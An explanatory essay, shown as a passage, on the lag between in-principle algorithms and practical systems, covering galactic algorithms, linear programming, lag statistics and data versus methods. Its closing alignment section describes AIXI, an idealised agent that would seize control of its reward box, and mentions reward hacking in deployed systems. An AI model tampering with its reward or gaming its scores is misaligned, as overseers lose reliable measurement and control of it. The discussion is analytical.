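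Some of the lost certainty can be recovered. In the simplified count above, replacing the conjecture with the theorem doubles the number of checks, a modest increase after a 60-fold gain in speed. Homomorphic encryption would lose more efficiency, because returning to unstructured lattices would bring back the much larger tables that designers adopted Ring-LWE to avoid.

### The dates for proofs and encrypted computation

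| | Proofs of correct computation | Computing on encrypted data |
|---|---|---|
| Specification date | 1991 | 2009 |
| Prototype date | 2011 | 2011 |
| Practical date | 2020 | 2021 for simple look-ups; none for general use by December 2026 |
| Lag | 29 years | 12 years for look-ups; 17 years so far for general use |

The practical date for proofs is the year when trading and payment services began using them to settle large batches of transactions on Ethereum without re-executing each one. Zcash had relied on proofs since 2016, but only for one fixed kind of calculation. Using that date instead would make the lag 25 years. If proofs must also have the proved 128-bit security that the Ethereum Foundation wants before validators depend on them, the lag is at least 35 years.

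## Which in-principle solutions never became practical?

Proofs of correct computation eventually came into use, but many other algorithms with excellent guarantees have never been used in practice. Many of these are galactic algorithms, which would outperform the alternatives only on impossibly large inputs. In *Galactic Algorithms*, Lipton (2010) credits the name to Ken Regan, a fellow theorist.

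### Multiplying matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the usual way of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications. If each matrix is cut into four blocks, the usual method needs eight products of blocks. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven, along with 18 additions or subtractions of blocks. Using his method repeatedly, to multiply the blocks themselves, reduces the total to about *n*^2.81 multiplications.

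If every addition and multiplication counts as one step, a single round of Strassen's method saves work on matrices more than 15 numbers wide. The threshold is higher on real computers, which handle the regular pattern of the usual method very efficiently. Lipton listed Strassen's method as galactic, and readers objected in the comments. One developer of matrix software reported that it overtook the best conventional programs at widths between 1,500 and 7,000, depending on the machine, and then saved 10–25%. Lipton conceded that it had once been galactic and that its status was now unclear.

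Its successors have not become practical. The table compares them on matrices 10,000 numbers wide, as if the constant factor in each running time were 1.

| Method | Exponent | Steps if the constant were 1 | Practical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 3 | 10^12 | Standard |
| Strassen (1969) | 2.81 | 1.7 × 10^11 | Some large matrices |
| Coppersmith and Winograd's approach, as refined by 2026 | 2.371 | 3 × 10^9 | None |
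| OpenAI (October 2026) | 2.25 | 10^9 | None |

OpenAI's proof showed that suitable algorithms exist but did not construct one. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, supplied an explicit algorithm and called it "galactic" too. Its basic step obtains *c* + 2 polynomial products from *c* multiplications of slightly longer polynomials. The exponent can't go below about 2.37 with *c* = 10, or about 2.26 with *c* = 100, so getting close to 2.25 requires a large *c*. But a large *c* makes the saving from each step tiny, so Pass multiplies the saving by repeating the step in many variables. With *c* = 100 and 20 variables, the construction already combines 102^20 products, or about 10^40.

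### Multiplying whole numbers

At school, children multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes about *n*² steps for *n*-digit numbers. Mathematicians thought this was the fastest method until a 23-year-old student found a better one in 1960 (Murtagh, 2026, *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*).

Later methods use the *fast Fourier transform*. *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026) illustrates it with 1234 × 5678. Before carrying, the columns of the answer contain 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32. The last is 4 × 8, and the one before it is 3 × 8 + 4 × 7. Carrying gives 7,006,652. The transform turns each number's digits into a list of values, the computer multiplies the two lists position by position, and a reverse transform recovers the columns. This method is practical for long numbers, taking slightly more than *n* log *n*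 steps for numbers with *n* digits.

Removing that "slightly more" led to galactic algorithms. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached *n* log *n*, but their proof covers only numbers with at least 2^(1729^12) bits, and 1729^12 is about 7 × 10^38. In 2026 OpenAI went below *n* log *n*. According to the tracking site Big O Speedrun, the first version takes on the order of

$$n\,(\log n)^{1-\delta}, \qquad \delta \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-55}.$$

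Even if both methods had the same constant, the new one would halve the work only once log *n* reached about 2^(6 × 10^54). Writing down the length of such an *n* would take about 6 × 10^54 binary digits. Better versions have since appeared. vitalik.eth thinks most, but not all, of the recent algorithms found by AI are galactic, meaning they are faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

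### An algorithm for every problem

In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Marcus Hutter, who also proposed AIXI, describes an algorithm that covers every well-defined problem. The algorithm spends part of its time searching all possible proofs for programs proven to solve the problem within some time limit. Meanwhile, it runs the program with the best limit found so far. Given only the definition of matrix multiplication, it would eventually find Strassen's method.

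Its running time is at most about five times the best provable limit, plus a delay that doesn't depend on the input. The delay becomes negligible for large enough inputs, but it can be enormous because a proof that is 500 bits long is one of 2^500 candidates. Jürgen Schmidhuber remarks in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that constants beyond 2^500 don't even make sense in this universe.

### How an unusable algorithm can still help

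Lipton gave four reasons to value galactic algorithms. Other algorithms can reuse their techniques, new kinds of computer may suit them, later researchers may improve them, and they can disprove beliefs about what is impossible.

Homomorphic encryption has become more practical. In 2010 a reader nominated Craig Gentry's scheme as a galactic algorithm, and another replied that somebody had already implemented it. Browsers and phones now use schemes descended from it for simple look-ups.

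Lipton's example of a method that depends on new computers was Peter Shor's method for factoring numbers, which needs a quantum computer. New hardware can also make a method less practical. Processors that perform several multiplications at once sped up the usual method of multiplying matrices more than Strassen's, so matrices must now be wider before Strassen's method is faster.

The November 2026 quantum attack on structured lattices fits the last reason. Aaronson says its constants are bad enough to make it impractical even on a quantum computer that could run Shor's algorithm. But he expects cryptographers to respond by falling back on less structured problems with larger keys.

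### Linear programming

*Linear programming* means choosing quantities to maximise a total, such as a factory's profit, within limits such as the materials and machine time available. In symbols, the task is to maximise *c*·*x* subject to *Ax* ≤ *b*. The limits define a region with flat sides, and if there is a best choice, at least one is at a corner.

George Dantzig's *simplex method* of 1947 solves linear programs by moving from corner to corner of the feasible region, improving the objective as it goes. On some contrived problems it visits exponentially many corners, yet *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) calls it "always fast in practice". Linear programming was therefore useful decades before anyone had a polynomial-time guarantee.

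Leonid Khachiyan provided the guarantee in 1979 with the *ellipsoid method*:

1. Start with a stretched ball, or ellipsoid, large enough to contain the solution.
2. Check whether its centre satisfies all the limits.
3. If not, use a violated limit to rule out half of the ellipsoid.
4. Enclose the other half in a new, slightly smaller ellipsoid, and return to step 2.

Once the centre satisfies the limits, the method can require a higher total and continue. Step 4 makes this slow, because with 1,000 variables the new ellipsoid has only about 0.05% less volume than the old one. Halving the ellipsoid's width in every direction takes about 1.4 million rounds, and each round updates a table of a million numbers.

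Narendra Karmarkar published a usable successor to Khachiyan's method in 1984, an *interior-point method* that moves through the inside of the region. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) gives running times of *n*⁴*L* for Khachiyan's method and *n*^3.5 *L* for Karmarkar's, where *L* is the number of bits needed to write down the problem. For 1,000 variables these formulas differ by a factor of only about 32, but the gap was much wider in practice because interior-point methods usually finish in a few dozen rounds, far fewer than their worst-case bound allows.

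A usable method came only five years after the first guaranteed one. Industry already depended on linear programming, which must have made the improvement easier to test and sell.

### Do high exponents come down?

Ladha and colleagues argue that such improvement is normal. They say many problems look exponential only because nobody has found a better method than trying every possibility, and that finding the first polynomial-time method takes a new idea, but refining it is much easier. They support this with three historical examples.

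| Problem | First polynomial-time method | Later methods |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | *n*⁴*L* (1979) | *n*^3.5 *L* (1984), about *n*^2.38 (2020) |
| Pairing up as many points of a network as possible | *V*²*E* (1965) | *VE* (1976), √*V* *E* (1980) |
| Factoring polynomials | *n*⁸ (1982) | *n*⁶ (1984), later about *n*³ |

*V* and *E* are the numbers of points and links in the network. In July 2026, Ladha and colleagues noted that nobody had improved on the pairing method in four decades. By October, *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) listed a nearly linear-time method for networks with few links among new OpenAI results.

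One of Lipton's readers cited an exception, an *n*^81 algorithm from bioinformatics that would need 10^81 steps for an input of size 10. Some approximation methods take about *n*^(1+1/ε) steps for a relative error of ε, so a 1% error means an exponent of 101. For the shortest tour through points on a map, researchers have reduced the exponent to 1, but the constant factor is very large.

Constants are a bigger problem for the argument than exponents. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour's method for testing whether one network contains a simplified copy of another has a low exponent but an enormous constant. The computer scientist David Johnson said that, for any network that fits in the universe, he would prefer an algorithm that takes *V*^70 steps, where *V* is the number of nodes, to a constant-time one with a constant like theirs. Gil Kalai's *The Argument against Quantum Computers* (2020)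 includes the condition that the argument omits, saying that polynomial time usually suggests a task is feasible, provided that the constants are mild.

The histories also come from problems that many people wanted to solve. Ladha and colleagues acknowledge that they are describing a social phenomenon, and the exponent of an algorithm that few people need may never fall. Matrix multiplication did get plenty of attention, and researchers lowered its exponent over 57 years, but most of that progress never reached working software. *Sparsifying the Operators of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2020) describes two separate branches of research, one lowering the exponent and the other looking for methods that work at ordinary matrix sizes.

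### When no better method exists

Some hoped-for methods will never become practical because mathematicians have proved that they don't exist. Matrix multiplication may be an example. Many experts expected its exponent to fall eventually to 2, but on November 24, 2026, OpenAI claimed to have proved that it is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that, if so, any method needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For matrices 10,000 numbers wide, that is about 5 × 10^8, compared with 10^12 for the usual method. Programmers may therefore still find large savings at that size, even if theorists can't lower the exponent below 9/4.

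Lower bounds can be galactic too. The proof that VP ≠ VNP concerns the *permanent*, which is calculated from a matrix like the determinant but without the minus signs. According to Aaronson, Anthropic's version proves that computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix takes at least on the order of exp((log *n*)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, which eventually exceeds every polynomial. If the hidden constant were 1, the bound for a 100 × 100 matrix would be about 2,100 operations, which is fewer than the matrix's 10,000 entries and far below the roughly 2^100 operations the best known method takes.

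Other theorems limit how good an approximation can be. The most important one concerns *unique games*, which are puzzles on a network. Each point needs one of *k* colours, and each link has a rule that lets the colour at either end determine the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each colour at one point and following the links.

In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, that the puzzle becomes extremely hard if even a few rules must be broken. For any small ε, with enough colours, it would be NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some colouring obeys at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from puzzles in which no colouring obeys more than a fraction ε. With ε = 1%, that means distinguishing puzzles in which at least 99% of the rules can be obeyed together from those in which at most 1% can. OpenAI proved the conjecture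 in October 2026. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof uses a new tree-based code and that experts are writing clearer versions.

The consequences extend beyond colouring puzzles to problems such as Max Cut, where the aim is to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Tossing a coin for each point achieves half of the maximum on average. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8%, using an extension of linear programming called *semidefinite programming*. Guaranteeing even slightly more is now known to be NP-hard, and the same is true for many other problems on which researchers use semidefinite programming.

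Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer and two colleagues at MIT rushed out a related result of their own in September. One consequence, according to 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), is that even when three colours are enough to colour a network so that linked points differ, finding such a colouring with any fixed number of colours, say a thousand, is NP-hard.

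As with SAT, these results concern the worst case, so a Max Cut program may still get 99% of the maximum on the networks its users care about.

### What approximation gains

Approximation made champion-level chess possible, but it helps less often than the famous cases suggest. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, surveyed 118 important computing problems. Approximation had significantly improved how running time grows with input size for about 20% of them. At the input sizes and error limits they tested, 85–90% of the problems showed no noticeable speedup.

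When approximation helped, it could save an enormous amount of computation. Between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard problems had polynomial-time approximations. Finding the shortest tour of one set of 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, while an approximate method guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times the shortest length in on the order of *n*³ steps for *n* stops. Approximation also raised the share of all problems solvable in linear time from 35% to 43%.

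The 20% figure is low partly because many problems have nothing to approximate. Sixty of the 118 problems had no approximation algorithms, often because the answer is yes or no. Li and colleagues found relevant approximation algorithms for only 28 problems, most of which benefited from them.

The survey ignores constant factors, so some of the improvements may appear only on inputs too large to arise in practice. It also counts only methods with a proved limit on the error, which excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2. Many more systems are evidently practical if they need neither exact answers nor a proved error limit, though users then have to judge them by testing.

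### Counting the waits that haven't ended

Chess, SAT solving and protein structure prediction are well known partly because somebody eventually made them work. An average lag taken from such cases leaves out every method that people are still waiting for, including these:

| Method | Specified | Wait by 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect chess by exhaustive search | 1950 | 76 years | Exponential search |
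| Protein structure by simulation | 1961 | 65 years | Too many time steps |
| Coppersmith–Winograd matrix multiplication | 1990 | 36 years | Constant factor |
| AIXI | 2000 | 26 years | No computer can run it exactly |
| Hutter's algorithm for every problem | 2002 | 24 years | Constant delay |

Statisticians call a wait *censored* if it hasn't ended yet. Suppose researchers specified ten methods 60 years ago. Five became practical after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years, and the other five are still unusable. Three of the ten became practical within 30 years, so we would estimate that a new method has a 30% chance of doing the same. If we counted only the five successes, whose average lag is 30 years, the estimate would be 60%.

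OpenAI's October release shows how much a success rate can depend on which problems are counted. The release contained results on 372 open problems, and the company said it had fully solved 63% of them. But according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the 372 were only about 9% of those attempted.

A list of successes is also biased toward short lags for recent methods, because any method specified in 2009 that is already practical took 17 years or less. Waiting longer would add the slow methods to the list, but not those that never become practical. If even one method in a group never becomes practical, the group has no finite average lag, though it still has a finite median if more than half of its methods eventually succeed.

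## Is there a typical lag, and what usually closes it?

Chess, SAT solving and six other problems took 12 to 232 years to go from an in-principle solution to a practical system. The median lag is 44.5 years, but other defensible dates give medians from about 10 years to at least 58.

| Problem | Specified | Prototype | Practical | Lag | What closed the gap | What people gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
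| Bayesian inference | 1763 | 1984 | 1995 | 232 years | Random sampling, desktop computers, general software | Exact probabilities |
| Chess | 1950 | 1957 | 1997 | 47 years | Limited search, a good evaluation function, custom chips | Perfect play |
| Go | 1950 | 1968 | 2016 | 66 years | Monte Carlo tree search, neural networks trained on games | Perfect play |
| SAT | 1960 | 1962 | 2001 | 41 years | Clause learning, faster propagation, more memory | Nothing, as answers stay exact |
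| Protein structure | 1961 | 2018 | 2020 | 59 years | Measured structures, related sequences, neural networks | The folding path |
| Training neural networks | 1970 | 1986 | 2012 | 42 years | Graphics chips, labelled data | Nothing, as the method never promised the best weights |
| Proofs of correct computation | 1991 | 2011 | 2020 | 29 years | New encodings, cryptographic commitments, a paying use | Security against a prover with unlimited computing power |
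| Encrypted look-ups | 2009 | 2011 | 2021 | 12 years | Cheaper schemes for narrow tasks | Generality, some safety margin |

The mean lag is 66 years, but it falls to 42 without Bayesian inference. A working prototype doesn't indicate how much longer a practical system will take. After a prototype worked, SAT solvers needed another 39 years, while protein structure prediction needed two.

### How much the choice of dates matters

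One could also reasonably count the lag from the introduction of the method that eventually worked, such as Monte Carlo tree search for Go. Another option is to use the earliest plausible start date or the strictest plausible standard for a practical system.

| Problem | Lag as defined | From the method that worked | Longest defensible count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference | 232 | 11 (Gibbs sampler, 1984) | 232 |
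| Chess | 47 | 14 (refined alpha-beta, 1983) | 56 (ordinary PC, 2006) |
| Go | 66 | 10 (Monte Carlo tree search, 2006) | 66 |
| SAT | 41 | 5 (clause learning, 1996) | About 80 (truth tables, 1920s) |
| Protein structure | 59 | 10 (direct coupling analysis, about 2010) | 60 (public release, 2021) |
| Training neural networks | 42 | 23 (LeCun's network, 1989) | 52 (control theory, 1960) |
| Proofs of correct computation | 29 | 13 (Ishai's commitment, 2007) | At least 35 (128-bit proved security) |
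| Encrypted computation | 12 | 10 (learning with errors, 2011) | At least 17 (general use) |
| **Median** | **44.5** | **10.5** | **At least 58** |

Changing the start date for Bayesian inference alone to 1953, when the Metropolis algorithm was published, lowers the median lag only to 42 years but cuts the longest lag from 232 years to 66.

These eight cases are also all famous successes. If we include the five unfinished waits listed earlier, using the standard Kaplan–Meier estimate, which accounts for waits that haven't ended, the median rises to 59 years.

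The short counts help historians see how quickly people exploit a good idea, but they are much less useful for forecasting, because somebody with only an in-principle solution doesn't know which later idea will work or when it will arrive.

### Did AI wait for data?

In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, the research scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross suggests that many famous AI advances had to wait for training data. He compares the ages of the algorithm and the dataset behind each of six advances.

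| Advance | Algorithm and its age | Dataset and its age |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 10 years | Spoken news articles and other texts, 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation, 17 years | 1.8 trillion words and symbols, same year |
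| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 20 years | 8.6 million documents, 1 year |
| GoogLeNet recognises objects, 2014 | Convolutional network, 25 years | ImageNet's competition photographs, 4 years |
| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 years | Arcade Learning Environment, 2 years |
| **Mean** | **About 18 years** | **Under 3 years** |

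Wissner-Gross concludes that the right algorithms may often already be in the literature, and that building good datasets might speed up AI breakthroughs about tenfold. The pattern is striking, but the comparison has serious flaws.

All six advances succeeded, so a dataset that sat unused for years is unlikely to appear among them. Neural networks outperformed other methods at speech recognition in 2009 on recordings about 19 years old, and in 2010 they set a record on handwritten digits that had been public for 12 years. Adding those two datasets would more than double the average age, from 2.7 years to 5.9.

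The dates aren't comparable either. Wissner-Gross usually dates an algorithm from an early version but dates some datasets from their latest version. Most of the programs used a "variant" of the published algorithm. Watson's documents count as one year old because IBM had updated them the year before, although Wikipedia, one of the sources, was about ten years old. The Atari "dataset" is a program for running games, most of which were older than Q-learning. The algorithms would look new too if they were dated from the variants the programs used.

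Even with perfect dates, the newest ingredient is not necessarily the one that held the system back. IBM more than doubled the number of chips in Deep Blue between the 1996 and 1997 matches, so the hardware was newer than the six-year-old database of games, and judging by recency would make hardware the limit. People also tend to assemble a large dataset when they expect computers and algorithms to be able to use it, so a recent dataset may be a sign that the other ingredients are ready.

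Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* makes a similar claim about language models, attributing all four of their big breakthroughs to new sources of data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a controlled experiment, which is better evidence than a list of dates. They took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small language models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

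That supports Wissner-Gross for small models. Patel and Han warn that larger models may benefit less from careful selection, because they have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Patel and Han also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made large training runs possible, which an experiment on small models can't measure.

### What happened to textbook algorithms

Famous AI systems are a small and unusual sample. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses a much broader one, drawn from problems described as important in 57 computer science textbooks. It covers 113 "algorithm families", each consisting of the methods for solving one problem, and traces their improvements through more than 1,137 research papers.

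They compared the number of steps that an old and a new method need in the worst case for an input of size *n*. Over *t* years, the yearly improvement is

$$\left(\frac{\text{steps}_{\text{old}}(n)}{\text{steps}_{\text{new}}(n)}\right)^{1/t} - 1.$$

One of the problems is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The obvious method in 1977 took about *n*³ steps, and by 1982 there was a method that took about *n*. For a list of 1,000 numbers, that cut the steps from about a billion to about a thousand in five years.

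Most problems have no such history. Almost half of the families showed little or no improvement, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because someone replaced an exponential method with a polynomial one. About 31% of the families had started with exponential time or worse. Progress also depended on the size of the input:

| Input size | Median improvement a year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
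|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

At 6% a year, an algorithm takes about 12 years to become twice as fast. At 28%, it takes less than three.

These results can't be converted directly into lags. Sherry and Thompson included only exact methods, which excludes most of what made chess programs and Bayesian inference practical. They also didn't count a change from one exponential method to another as an improvement, because they considered the problem still intractable. By that measure, clause learning was no improvement, although it let engineers solve formulas with thousands of variables. Some families that show no improvement may therefore already have useful solvers. In others, the first method may already have been the best possible.

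In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) measured performance instead of worst-case bounds. SAT solvers in recent competitions had become 5–15% faster each year. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs about one stone (a standard unit of handicap) a year over three decades. The largest number anyone had factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year. Some programs for mixed integer programming, where some quantities must be whole numbers, had doubled in speed every year.

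In these areas, Grace estimated that the gains from better algorithms were 50–100% as large as those from hardware. Progress looked fairly smooth from year to year, whereas Sherry and Thompson found rare, large jumps. Both findings can be right, because developers improve programs continually, while an algorithm's worst-case bound changes only when somebody proves a new theorem.

Grace also warned that people tend to report on algorithms that have improved quickly. For example, studies that chose their SAT problems after the fact found much faster progress than the competitions did. The physics simulations and integer programs drew attention partly because they had improved, so the estimates for them are probably optimistic.

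### When a better method needs a bigger machine

Estimates like Grace's subtract hardware's contribution from overall progress. This works only if a better algorithm helps equally on every machine, and in AI it often doesn't.

Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by removing the period's innovations from a small model, one at a time and together. Combined, the changes they tested reduced computation by less than a factor of 10. Adding published estimates for the innovations they didn't test still gave a factor of less than 100.

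They then compared LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. The LSTM is an older kind of neural network for text, and the Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind modern language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly loose error target, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. If the trend continues to the largest computing budgets of 2023, the switch to an early form of Transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 352.

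Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in this way. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes whose benefit depends on size, the switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing computation between a larger network and more text. On a small budget of 10^16 operations, better algorithms may have cut the computation needed by a factor of only about 20 over the period, less than the 32-fold improvement the researchers attribute to hardware in a decade.

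The largest of these figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, or below 10^17 for LSTMs, while the 2023 budget was about 10^22. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that someone might find better settings for large LSTMs, which would narrow the gap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that algorithms help equally at every size and leaves a direct test for future work.

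The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one series of ever larger Transformers improves by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with simpler Transformers. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that this distortion is small inside AI companies, which probably measure their progress every few months.

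Methods that need large machines can take longer to become practical because they look unimpressive until somebody runs them at full size. Backpropagation may have been delayed this way in the 1990s, when support vector machines beat it at reading digits. But this pattern may not be inevitable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large machines because their machines kept getting larger. In that case, they might have found other methods had computing power stopped growing.

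### Inventions usually follow soon after their parts

Other technologies offer a larger sample. In 2026 Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, had the AI model Claude estimate when each of 166 inventions first became feasible. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* calls the result reassuring because most useful technologies appeared quite soon after they became possible.

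The aeroplane is a typical example. It needed a light, powerful engine, which became available around 1880, so powered flight was feasible by the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, about 15 years later. The stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete came much later than they could have.

An AI model's estimate of a feasible date is a judgement about an event that didn't happen. Claude presumably relied on histories written by people who knew how each invention turned out, and such histories tend to emphasise the part that arrived last. Potter published the prompt and the full answers, so historians can check individual dates. The list also includes only inventions that somebody eventually made, the same bias as in the eight computing cases.

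The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* would measure the lag from a similar point, when an invention is technically possible and somebody will pay for it. It treats a lag of many years as normal for a modern invention, and several decades as normal for one from the eighteenth or nineteenth century. By this measure AlexNet took only about two years, because although programmers got a convenient way to use graphics chips in 2007, they didn't get ImageNet's competition photographs until 2010. Proofs of correct computation also show why a buyer matters, since they developed much faster after blockchains gave people a reason to pay for them.

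Software itself seems to spread more slowly. Pfleeger (1999), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, describes a 1985 study by Samuel Redwine and William Riddle of technologies such as Unix and formal verification. The technologies took 11 to 23 years, with a mean of 17, to go from a formulated concept to the point where they could become popular. That is close to Wissner-Gross's 18 years, but probably by coincidence. Redwine and Riddle mixed ideas, products and government standards, and Pfleeger criticises their loose definition of a technology. They also measured when a technology was ready to spread, which can be much later than its first practical use.

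### Hardware, methods, data or an easier goal?

People accepted an easier goal in six of the eight cases, all except SAT and neural networks. But the time they took to accept it was rarely most of the delay. Shannon proposed giving up perfect play in the same 1950 paper that described how to achieve it, and computers still took 47 years to reach champion-level chess. Statisticians did lose time by not accepting an easier goal sooner. Physicists had accepted random sampling in 1953, but most statisticians ignored it until 1990.

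New methods were essential in at least seven cases, with backpropagation as the possible exception. Better hardware helped in every case, but hardware alone could not have closed a gap caused by exponential search. Data was decisive for recognising photographs and predicting protein structures, and important for the first version of AlphaGo. Data hardly mattered for SAT solvers or cryptography, because the rules of those problems already contain all the necessary information.

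*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes half or more of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power. That share implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use the extra power, so it doesn't measure the contribution of hardware alone.

Hardware's share of the gain also depends on the unit. In hippke's comparison of chess engines, it was 23% in Elo points but about 44% on a logarithmic scale of speed. The Time Leap Challenge for SAT solvers suggests that some gains can't be credited to hardware or software alone, since about half of the combined gain appeared only when new solvers ran on new machines.

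New methods seem to have done the most to close the lag, with hardware a close second. People usually had to accept an easier goal to succeed, and they did so early. Data ranged from essential to irrelevant, depending on the problem. This ranking is based on eight well-known cases, so a few more could easily change it.

### Have lags become shorter?

Lags appear to have shortened, but recent methods have had less time to show a long one. The five methods specified between 1950 and 1970 took 41 to 66 years, proofs of correct computation took 29, and encrypted look-ups took 12.

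Dividing each lag by the number of years since the method was specified removes most of this effect. Chess took 62% of the available time, Go 87%, SAT 62%, protein structure 91%, neural networks 75%, proofs 83%, encrypted look-ups 71% and Bayesian inference 88%. These percentages show no clear trend.

A fairer comparison allows every method 30 years and includes the failures. None of the methods from 1950 to 1970 became practical within 30 years. Two of the five specified since 1990 did, proofs of correct computation and encrypted look-ups. The other three are Coppersmith–Winograd matrix multiplication, AIXI and Hutter's algorithm for every problem, though the last two haven't had 30 years yet. This is some evidence that lags have shortened, but it rests on two cryptographic methods, one of which covers only narrow tasks.

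Sherry and Thompson's data show no sign that better theory was speeding up progress. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families already known, and the rate fell in later decades. Some of those algorithms may have reached their mathematical limits, and researchers may have turned to approximate methods. However, the data end in 2019, several years before AI models began to find new algorithms in large numbers.

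## Would alignment get idealized solutions first?

For all eight problems with a measured lag, people knew an exact method long before anyone could use it. Alignment as a whole has no such method yet, and AI companies already use methods that nobody derived from an ideal one. Researchers disagree about whether to still look for the ideal first.

### Poe and the chess machine

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a touring machine that appeared to play chess. He argued, correctly, that a person was hiding inside, and also that no machine could play chess. *Poe Exposes Maelzel's Automated Chess Player, Part II* (Ellison, 2017) recounts that Poe saw "no analogy" between the chess player and Charles Babbage's calculating machine. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess move doesn't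 follow necessarily from the last one, and the opponent can do as he likes.

*unbounded analysis* calls this sophisticated for its time, because Poe had noticed the branching that makes chess hard to compute. But he didn't see that a machine could work through the branches. Shannon described how to do this 114 years later, after Turing and others had worked out what computation is. A faster machine wouldn't have helped Poe, because he lacked the idea of a search tree.

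The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, used this story in 2015 to explain its research. It divided open problems in AI into those that people could solve by brute force, given enough computing power, and those they couldn't solve even then. MIRI worked on the second group because it thought a programmer who can't say how to solve a problem on a computer the size of Jupiter is probably missing a basic concept.

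Its example was a computer whose only goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The computer would have to model the world, predict the results of different plans and choose the plan that leads to the most diamond. The known brute-force way to model the world is to try every program that fits the observations, as in Solomonoff induction. Those programs predict sensor readings, but nothing in them is labelled "carbon atom", so the computer can't count the diamond in a predicted future. It would also have to keep the same goal after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles.

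MIRI's argument is sound, since any practical program would also run on an unlimited computer, but it doesn't follow that people have to find the ideal version first. Deep Blue did develop from Shannon's search tree, but AlphaFold 2 made little use of simulated physics.

*unbounded analysis* also warns that even with an unbounded solution to chess, a usable program may be 47 years away. It adds that a theorist can assume away the hard part of a problem, as with the agent that approves its successor by simulating it exactly. The article's remedy is to turn the objection into a new requirement, in this case that the agent must approve its successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Theorists then considered an agent that searches for logical proofs about its successor, and found that they didn't know how to build that one either, even with unlimited computing, which at least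 identified a gap in their understanding.

Nobody can run such a program, so mistakes that a test would expose can go unnoticed. Work on the successor problem remained theoretical for about nine years.

### What AIXI revealed about misalignment

AIXI, the ideal agent that weighs every program as an explanation of its world, chooses the actions it predicts will bring the most reward. Suppose the reward comes from a box that scores the agent's answers. AIXI's hypotheses predict the box's score, and only the score matters to the agent, not how the box arrives at it. If the agent can reach the box, its best plan may be to open it and make it output the highest score forever.

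*unbounded analysis* calls AIXI a watershed because anyone could work out from its exact formula that the agent would try to seize control of its reward, and its designer could not reply that he had meant something else. Critics had worried about such behaviour before, but the designer of a vaguely described agent could always give that reply.

People discovered this problem without running AIXI, which is the best evidence that an algorithm can help with alignment even if nobody can run it. A milder form, *reward hacking*, occurs in systems that people do run, when a program scores well without doing what its designers wanted. But AIXI only revealed the problem, and its formula doesn't include a solution.

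### Logical induction

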